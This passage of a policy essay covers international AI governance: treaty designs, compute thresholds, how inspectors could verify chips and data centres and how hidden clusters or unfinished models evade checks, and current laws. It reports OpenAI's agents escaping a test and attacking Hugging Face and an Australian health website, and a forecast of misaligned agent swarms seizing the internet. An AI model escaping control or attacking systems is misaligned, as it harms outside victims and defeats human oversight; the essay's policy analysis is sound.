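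The draft also bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or endangers the monitoring, but exempts narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but think it necessary. They note that the US government already restricts the publication of nuclear research, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The nuclear comparison holds only in part, because a bomb programme needs uranium or plutonium, while an AI researcher can test many ideas on a few rented chips. The rules would therefore restrict work in ordinary university departments.

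Belfield would let training continue under national licences. A company might have to show that a large training run was acceptably safe, protect the model from theft, report how it used its chips and pass independent tests before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify each country's licensing system. One country could then recognise another's licences instead of repeating the tests. In aviation, the United States similarly relies on foreign governments to oversee their airlines that fly there, but if American officials find that oversight inadequate, the airlines cannot add new routes.

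Countries are more likely to accept licensing than a ban, because none of them has to give up its AI industry. But licensing would not necessarily slow AI development, since companies could all continue as fast as before if they all passed their tests.

Governments that cannot agree on limits can sign a framework convention, a general treaty that sets aims and creates institutions, and add binding protocols later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but did not require them to cut any chemical. The Montreal Protocol added the cuts two years later. Its members can tighten existing limits by a decision that binds them all, without a new treaty. This procedure would suit AI limits that go out of date within a year. Climate diplomacy is a less encouraging precedent, because countries signed a framework convention in 1992 and the first protocol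 with binding targets did not take effect until 2005.

These designs would treat the same project very differently. Suppose that a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations:

| Design | What the company would face | What other countries would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's draft treaty | A ban | Where chips are, what they compute and what researchers work on |
| National licences with a threshold of 10²⁶ | No extra rules, because the run is too small | The size of the run |
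| Red lines | Freedom to train, but a ban if the model can do forbidden things | What the model can do |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Freedom to train, then limits on using the model to build the next one | How the company uses the model internally |
| A framework convention | No limit until a protocol adds one | Nothing at first |

### How the parties would check

Anthropic has said that a meaningful slowdown would require laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the statement and calls the idea an extremely complex form of arms control. Verification would probably start with hardware, because it is the easiest part of AI development to see.

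**Counting chips.** Frontier AI depends on specialised chips that very few companies can make. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, whereas each of the nuclear-related goods that governments control has between 6 and 59. A registry could give every new chip an identity at the factory and record each later owner. Chips already in use are harder to trace. The institute's draft would have intelligence agencies and police look for them, using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity use and informants. Clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be allowed only in monitored buildings.

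The limit is so low because a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could easily carry out a run that needs approval, though it would struggle to break the draft's outright ban. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, the cluster would need only a week to reach 10²² operations but about two years to reach 10²⁴.

A chip count also depends on an accurate starting figure. If the world has 10 million such chips and the count misses 1 per cent, the missing 100,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than two weeks. Even a perfect count does not show what the chips are being used for.

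**Inspecting data centres.** *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to find or rule out undeclared sites. Suppliers of specialised equipment can reveal who has bought it. Inspectors can visit during construction and compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms. Once the data centre is running, cameras can show whether anyone removes chips or interferes with the monitoring equipment.

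A very large training site is hard to hide. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. But developers are getting better at spreading training across many smaller sites, which makes searching for big buildings less useful. Records of who holds each chip would still help detect hidden training, and so would whistleblowers.

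Inspectors inside a data centre need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one (inference). Network traffic can help them tell, because training makes thousands of chips exchange data almost constantly, while answering users' questions needs much smaller groups of chips. Newer training methods make the two harder to tell apart, because models now learn partly by attempting tasks over and over, and each attempt looks like ordinary use.

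Monitoring built into the chips might settle more of these cases. In one scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late response may mean that the chip is busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which protects trade secrets but also means that a late response proves little by itself.

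Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical methods for verifying an agreement were not yet feasible, but that physical inspection could often take their place. Inspectors may learn secrets from a rival's data centre, so a government has to weigh better verification against worse security.

Hardware checks cannot detect a new algorithm, which has no physical form, so the institute's draft relies on intelligence work, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. An employee can report a forbidden project or explain the real purpose of a computation that looked harmless. These sources are least reliable for secret state projects, which the parties most need to detect, because an engineer who exposed one in China or the United States would risk prison.

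Together, these methods would make a large secret project difficult and expensive. They are much weaker against a small project, or against a state that controls the building and wants to deceive inspectors. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of finished models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but it rated none adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, though a second rater gave the same rating to five of the seven that both assessed.

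Better verification methods will take time to develop, which is a reason to begin before countries agree on a treaty. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### What arms control can and cannot teach

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply and still limited their nuclear weapons. The blog Continuations makes this comparison in reply to people who say that China and America could never verify a slowdown. The two superpowers succeeded partly because they chose limits they could check.

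The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where the United States and the Soviet Union could detect each other's explosions from a distance. It left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes. Verifying a ban on underground tests would have required on-site inspections, and the two governments could not agree on how many to allow.

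SALT I, the 1972 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Satellite images showed how many silos and submarines each country had, but not how many warheads were inside a missile, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands of warheads. Something similar could happen under a cap on training compute if better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

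This kind of treaty could cover chips and large data centres fairly well, since inspectors can find and count them. It would be poorly suited to regulating the speed of recursive self-improvement, because the work looks like ordinary software development and researchers have no agreed unit for measuring its speed.

Amodei's latest proposal partly avoids that difficulty by setting a waiting period. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. An inspector would only have to establish when the model was finished and when engineers first used it for research, rather than measure progress. A company could still cheat by using an unfinished version.

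The longer the wait, the more it would slow a company. Suppose each generation of models takes 90 days to build and work on the next cannot start until the wait is over. Without a wait, a company would produce about four generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce this to 3.5, and a 90-day wait to two. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers could carry on with the older model in the meantime.

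The IAEA is the usual model for an AI inspectorate, and its record is mixed. In the 1980s its inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government worked secretly on a bomb elsewhere. The agency responded by seeking wider powers to visit undeclared sites, which an AI agency would need from the start. Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be copied in minutes by anyone who holds them. Scher and colleagues therefore want to prevent dangerous models from being created. Once such models exist, a treaty would have to control how people use chips everywhere, which would be far more intrusive.

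### Why compute thresholds go out of date

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Scher and colleagues assumed that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that it falls by a factor of about six each year.

At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year (10²⁶ divided by 6) and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two (10²⁶ divided by 36). The table continues the calculation and shows roughly how many H100s could do the training in 100 days, again assuming that each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

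| Years from now | Operations, if efficiency rises sixfold a year | H100s needed | Operations, if it rises threefold | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 11,600 | 10²⁶ | 11,600 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,900 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,900 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 320 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 54 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 430 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 9 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 140 |

At the faster rate, it would take less than four years before a cluster small enough to escape monitoring under the institute's draft could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁶ one. At the slower rate, it would take six. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

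These figures are rough. A yearly average may not hold for every skill, and some small models are good only because they learned from the output of larger ones, which a cap would prevent. A ban on research would also slow the trend, which is the institute's main reason for wanting one.

Governments' existing thresholds would become outdated just as fast. President Biden's revoked order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but a developer could soon have trained an equally capable model with fewer operations and not had to report it. The European Union applies extra duties above 10²⁵ operations. At the sixfold rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

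Outsiders also struggle to tell how much computing a model took. Scher and colleagues could make confident estimates for only some well-known models, because companies publish too little data. Estimating the computing used by a secret project abroad would be even harder, so inspectors would need the project's internal records.

Belfield expected governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covered only a few frontier systems. But to keep covering models of the same capability, at Ho and colleagues' rate, they would have to divide it by six every year. By the third year they would have to police training runs on 54 chips, which would cost about $1.7 million at 2025 prices, an amount many universities could afford.

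A lower threshold would still miss capability a model gains after training. Ansari points out that a developer can let a model reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. A capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might then take only 10²⁴. Yet the EU's rules set no threshold for the computing a model uses while it runs.

A compute threshold can help regulators decide which companies to examine first, but a long-lasting agreement could not depend on a fixed threshold. It would need tests of what models can do, and perhaps a limit on the total number of chips a company or country may add. Continuations suggests limiting the growth of data centres, on the grounds that recursive self-improvement depends heavily on adding huge amounts of computing capacity. This rule would treat a data centre that serves hospitals the same as one used to build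 superintelligence, but inspectors could check compliance.

### Violators, and countries that stay outside

Inspectors can report violations of an agreement, but another body has to punish them. The IAEA refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. An AI agency that relied on the Council in the same way could do little about violations by these two countries, whose compliance would matter most.

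The institute's draft puts an executive council in charge, made up at first of the United States and China, and keeps it small so that it can change the rules quickly. Penalties begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those fail, members may use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. That wording could allow sabotage or force, which raises Thierer's objection that global control could itself become dangerous. If either of the two leading members cheats, the most likely penalty is that the other starts racing again.

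Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the UN General Assembly should begin work on verification, and that the power to certify dangerous systems should go to a body that does not belong to any one coalition. Countries with no frontier AI companies would then have a say over risks they also bear. But a body with nearly 200 members would probably struggle to revise a technical limit every year.

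Critics of a slowdown say that any agreement would restrain only those who honor it. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an opinion newsletter, argues that nobody could verify Chinese compliance, so a pacing agreement would in practice slow only the United States. Some advocates of slowing down share the worry. Amodei told Good Morning America (2026) that a pause would work only if geopolitical adversaries joined it and everyone could verify it, and that he did not expect China to act responsibly.

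Dossier is right that satellites cannot observe an algorithm, but the claim that no inspector could work in an authoritarian country is wrong. Under a missile treaty signed in 1987, American inspectors spent years stationed outside a Soviet missile factory, and China accepts international inspections of its chemical industry. The critics' case is strongest against rules on research and self-improvement and weakest against limits on large data centres.

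An agreement can also put countries that stay outside it at a disadvantage. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. A government that refused to join would lose access to the hardware it needs to cheat on a large scale. Most countries would face heavy pressure to join, because they cannot make such chips themselves.

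The threat of losing access to advanced chips would put less pressure on China, because the United States already restricts that access and China is building its own chip industry. An offer to restore access might be more persuasive. However, Amodei wants to keep the export controls because he believes a wider American lead would create more room to negotiate.

Members of an agreement could also apply pressure by keeping uncertified models out of their markets, much as EU law already applies to foreign companies that offer AI models in Europe. A company that wants European and American customers would then have to comply wherever it was based. This would not stop a military project, which needs no customers, and it would do little about models that anyone can download for free.

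A third reply is that China might not gain much from refusing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. They learn from American models and methods and are short of chips. If American companies held new models back for longer, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, and the gap might stay the same. Limiting American companies' computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

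This analysis suggests that the United States could slow down somewhat without a treaty. How much more it needs to slow down depends on how long the safety work takes. Amodei's first essay argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, then try hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

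## What governments have done, and what blocks them

No government has ordered the pause that Lifland wants, but several have passed laws on frontier AI. The European Union can fine a developer that neglects the risk of losing control of a model, and California can fine one that ignores its own safety plan. Companies are supposed to step in "if governments do not act", so whether they should step in now depends on whether these laws count as acting.

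### Binding law, present and planned

The main laws and plans demand very different things of a developer:

| | Status in December 2026 | What a developer must do about catastrophic risk | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August | Assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
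| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| Council of Europe convention | Ratified by the EU in May | Nothing directly, because the duties fall on governments | None for developers |
| Australia's plan | Announced on 10 November, with no draft law yet | Manage serious risks, allow outside evaluation, report incidents quickly | "Significant", amount undecided |

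The strictest EU duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that developers of these models must address, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order developers to fix problems and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU.

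Under the penalty clause, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider any commitments the developer made under the EU's voluntary code of practice, so companies have some reason to sign the code. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed, that Musk's company had accepted only the safety and security chapter, and that Meta had not signed.

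The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, within a month of its powers taking effect, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

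The Act may not cover a model that a company has never released, even if the model breaks out during a test. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market, and its preamble excludes some purely internal uses. The events of 2026 suggest that this is where the Act needs to be strongest. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's July breach from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported.

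SB 53 relies more on publicity than on inspection. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Each company writes its own plan, but the plan has some legal force because the state's attorney general can sue a company that doesn't follow it.

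California's law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But a loss of control generally counts only if it causes death or injury, so OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. And a $1 million penalty is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its convention on AI for signature in 2024. Governments that join must assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention would not make any laboratory slow down. Each government chooses how to apply these duties to private companies, and national security is exempt.

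After OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, the government published the recommendations of a review on 10 November, called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and announced that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six duties. In addition to meeting those in the table, companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changing standards. A new regulator would enforce the duties with help from the country's AI Safety Institute.

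Australia has not yet decided which companies the law will cover, what counts as a serious risk, when the duties will start, or whether regulators may use a company's own incident reports against it. Allowing regulators to use the reports this way would give companies a reason to report late or say little, but a ban could let a company escape punishment by reporting what it did.

### Statements, panels and a hotline

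International action has been much weaker. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN General Assembly. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reported that 22 political leaders backed it, representing 21 countries and the EU. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and Kenya, but not the United States, China, Britain or France.

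The leaders asked companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. They asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed certain capability thresholds. The statement was not binding, did not define those thresholds and did not ask for a slowdown. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, said he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency inside the UN system. But the Greek news site Enikos reported that he wanted to keep the question open so that nobody would reject the idea just because the UN was involved.

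On 22 September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The Security Council took up the subject the next day, and Yoshua Bengio and major AI companies were due to speak. The Council's resolutions can bind every member state, but the United States and China can veto them.

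The UN has also created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who assess the evidence, much as the UN's climate panel does for global warming, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a regular forum for governments to discuss AI. Neither can order a government or a company to do anything, and both exclude military uses. The panel could still help governments agree on how dangerous AI is, and they are unlikely to agree on limits until they do.

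The talks between the United States and China matter more, since nearly all frontier developers are in those two countries. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

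A hotline could help if, say, an American AI agent attacked a Chinese bank and Beijing had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate, but it wouldn't make such an attack less likely.

### The United States

American policy is hard to describe because President Trump keeps changing how he talks about it. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

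The Trump administration has created a coordinating body but no binding rules. On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure. It had no statutory authority or budget, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House also has a safety accord with several companies, but it is voluntary and carries no penalties.

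The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification organisations. The government would license these organisations and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to stop the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

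The word "imminent" could make the emergency power hard to use. For example, a test might show that an unreleased model can design a dangerous virus, but the company keeps the model on a locked server. The danger would be serious, but an official might struggle to prove that a catastrophe was about to happen. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix such weaknesses earlier.

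Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, has caused the most opposition. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June would block, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, and federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the federal rules were weaker, Americans would have less protection than they have now. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that it overrides only less stringent state laws and adds audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, it will expire and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

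The new Congress will be friendlier to regulation. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

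Some members of Congress want to go much further than the FRONTIER Act. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to regulate it. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

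In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

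On 30 November Amodei published five principles for legislation that were considerably stricter:

- risk assessments before a company trains a powerful model or uses it internally, as well as before release;
- compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with power to block unsafe models;
- evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's;
- the wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to improve its successors;
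- limits on training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass set thresholds and its safeguards have not kept up.

The last principle would let a regulator act on the virus-designing model while it was still on its locked server. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. He argued that voluntary commitments are not enough because one company that backs out can endanger the public.

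The principles are not yet a bill, and critics doubt both their strength and Anthropic's sincerity. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who thought the industry could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project objected that regulators don't know how to reliably tell which models will be dangerous, so approval might only give reckless companies an official endorsement. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked much of the essay but noted that the only federal bill Anthropic had backed, the leaked draft, did almost none of what Amodei now proposed. He suggested testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill and publicly asking whether the company supports it.

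### The obstacles

The rivalry between America and China gives both governments a reason to wait. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, describes each side's position. The United States sees little reason to accept limits from abroad because it hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights. Trump has cited the danger of China catching up to argue for milder rules, while Amodei has cited it to argue for tighter chip controls.

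Many smaller countries depend on American or Chinese technology and fear losing access or investment if they regulate strictly. The EU also comes under pressure, despite having a larger market than any of them. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. A large fine under the AI Act could provoke the same response.

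Laws also take far longer to make than AI models. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models more than five years later. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft was 269 pages long and covered matters handled by as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills and put the frontier safety rules in a separate one. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow", and by mid-September none of the bills had reached a vote of the full House.

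Companies spend heavily to influence governments. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. Governments also lobby each other. France and Germany successfully pushed for weaker duties on general-purpose models in the AI Act because they worried about competitiveness.

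Lobbying is most effective where officials cannot check what a company tells them, and few governments have enough experts to do so. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). Wilkinson and colleagues say most agencies cannot hire enough technical staff or afford the computing power to test frontier models, and so rely on what developers choose to report or show them.

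Lack of expertise is probably the easiest of these obstacles to fix, because a government can hire engineers and buy computing time without anyone else's agreement, but it cannot end the rivalry between two other countries.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think the other obstacles will remain until there is a crisis. They argue that better summits and clearer principles cannot overcome governments' conflicting interests, but that a crisis can until attention moves elsewhere. It makes inaction worse for governments than cooperation, weakens the people who usually block change and concentrates authority among a few people.

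Their most successful example is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. Banks failed in many major economies at once, so governments shared an interest in finding a remedy, and experts broadly understood how the trouble was spreading. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. Within a few years, governments had created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system, and agreed on the Basel III rules, which require banks to hold more capital against losses.

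The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 led to cooperation that the Cold War had blocked. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a treaty they had negotiated through the agency. It requires countries to notify one another of accidents that might send radiation across a border.

In May 2017, WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers and demanded payment, infected over 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed, because no international body had the authority or a plan to create them.

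COVID-19 was far deadlier than any of these but led to few lasting international institutions. Governments argued over where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and distrusted one another's experts, and the World Health Organization could not make them cooperate. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce good rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers about equally, people trust the relevant experts, and institutions already exist to handle it.

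They therefore advise preparing before the crisis comes. Governments should draft agreements in separate parts that they can combine to suit the emergency, and decide which red lines would trigger them. They could follow the example of the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. American officials had a text ready years before countries agreed to the amendment. Governments should also give their AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, set up private channels between officials, and build tools for shutting down a dangerous model. Companies, which hold most of the information about failures, should agree now on how they would share it.

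This preparation costs little and would be worth doing even if no crisis came, because better incident reporting or more engineers would also be useful in normal times. Relying on a crisis to produce the agreement itself is much riskier.

The worst AI disaster might leave nobody able to write the rules, so the strategy works only if a smaller disaster comes first, frightens people enough and leads them to the right conclusion. An AI disaster might also not meet the conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues set. If an agent running on a freely downloadable model shut down a country's power grid, investigators might never find out who had started the agent. If the victim was American and the model Chinese, or the reverse, the two governments might blame each other instead of cooperating, much as they did over COVID-19.

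A crisis can also produce bad rules. Officials who must act within days may write rules that address the last accident but fail to prevent a different one, or give themselves emergency powers that they later keep. Poorer countries had little say in the financial reforms after 2008, although the crisis had hurt them too. Wilkinson and colleagues chose their three main cases to show different kinds of response, so we cannot use them to estimate how often a crisis leads to lasting reform.

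The paper came out in March 2026, before OpenAI's agents escaped, so the incidents that summer are a small test of its theory. The cause was clear because OpenAI admitted it. Australia promised a law, more than 20 leaders asked for international oversight, and members of Congress wrote stricter bills. But the leaders' statement was not binding, and the United States and China agreed to a hotline but not to any limits. So far the response resembles the one to WannaCry, with reform inside some countries but little international reform. A worse incident might lead to more, though the EU passed its AI Act without any AI disaster, which suggests that at least regional law can be passed without one.

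### In what sense governments have acted

Governments have passed laws on disclosure and basic safety. A frontier developer that sells in Europe and trains large models in California must already assess catastrophic risks, publish a safety plan and report certain accidents, and it can be fined if it does not. Companies therefore cannot cite a lack of law as the reason they must regulate themselves in these areas.

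Some governments have acted on testing and reporting, but almost none has acted on the slowdown that Amodei and others have called for. No law in force limits the speed of recursive self-improvement, and no agreement between the United States and China restricts what developers in either country may build. The EU could order a dangerous model off its market, but the developer could keep using it elsewhere to build the next one.

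## The argument that companies should act when governments do not

Governments have left the speed of AI development almost entirely to the companies. A company can slow its own research tomorrow without a treaty or a vote in Congress, and many people conclude that it should. They seldom set out their reasoning in full, but their essays and interviews suggest six premises:

1. The danger is grave and near.
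2. Binding rules will come too late or not at all.
3. Developers control the hazard and know it best.
4. Whoever controls a hazard must reduce it.
5. Voluntary action does reduce it.
6. Voluntary action does not make later law less likely or worse.

If all six claims are true, companies should limit themselves now. "Whoever controls a hazard must reduce it" is a moral claim. The other five are mostly factual, but people who agree on the facts can still disagree about which dangers are grave and which laws are worse.

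### How well the premises hold up

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and more as models improved. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who later ran global affairs at Meta, thinks technology leaders exaggerate the dangers of AI. Lester (2026), in *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*, quotes him calling it "just nonsense" that AI would become a Terminator-like robot and kill everyone.

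The botnet Amodei describes needs no robots, so Clegg's remark doesn't answer him. But Amodei's forecast is still one well-informed person's guess. The case for giving up a year of progress depends much more on that guess than the case for some voluntary action, which holds without it because OpenAI's agents have already harmed outsiders and OpenAI had a duty to prevent that.

If Amodei is right about the timing, binding rules will probably be late. A new Congress would have to pass a bill, get it past the president and create a body to enforce it before the autumn of 2027. The claim that rules will not come at all is harder to defend, since the EU and California already have laws and Australia has promised one.

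Governments could also do more with the laws they have. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, repeats an argument by Lina Khan, former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could enforce its rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Companies also influence how quickly new laws pass, and a company that has lobbied against a bill is in a poor position to cite the lack of a law.

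Developers control the hazard while a model stays on their servers. They decide when to train it, what it can access and whether to release it. They lose most of that control once they publish the weights. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told GeekWire that any model able to design new molecules should have compulsory monitoring, and that the rules should stop companies from copying the model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. A developer can't guarantee that the monitoring will stay in place on a model anyone can download.

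Developers usually know more about their models than outsiders do, but they may know less about what the models are doing to other people, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

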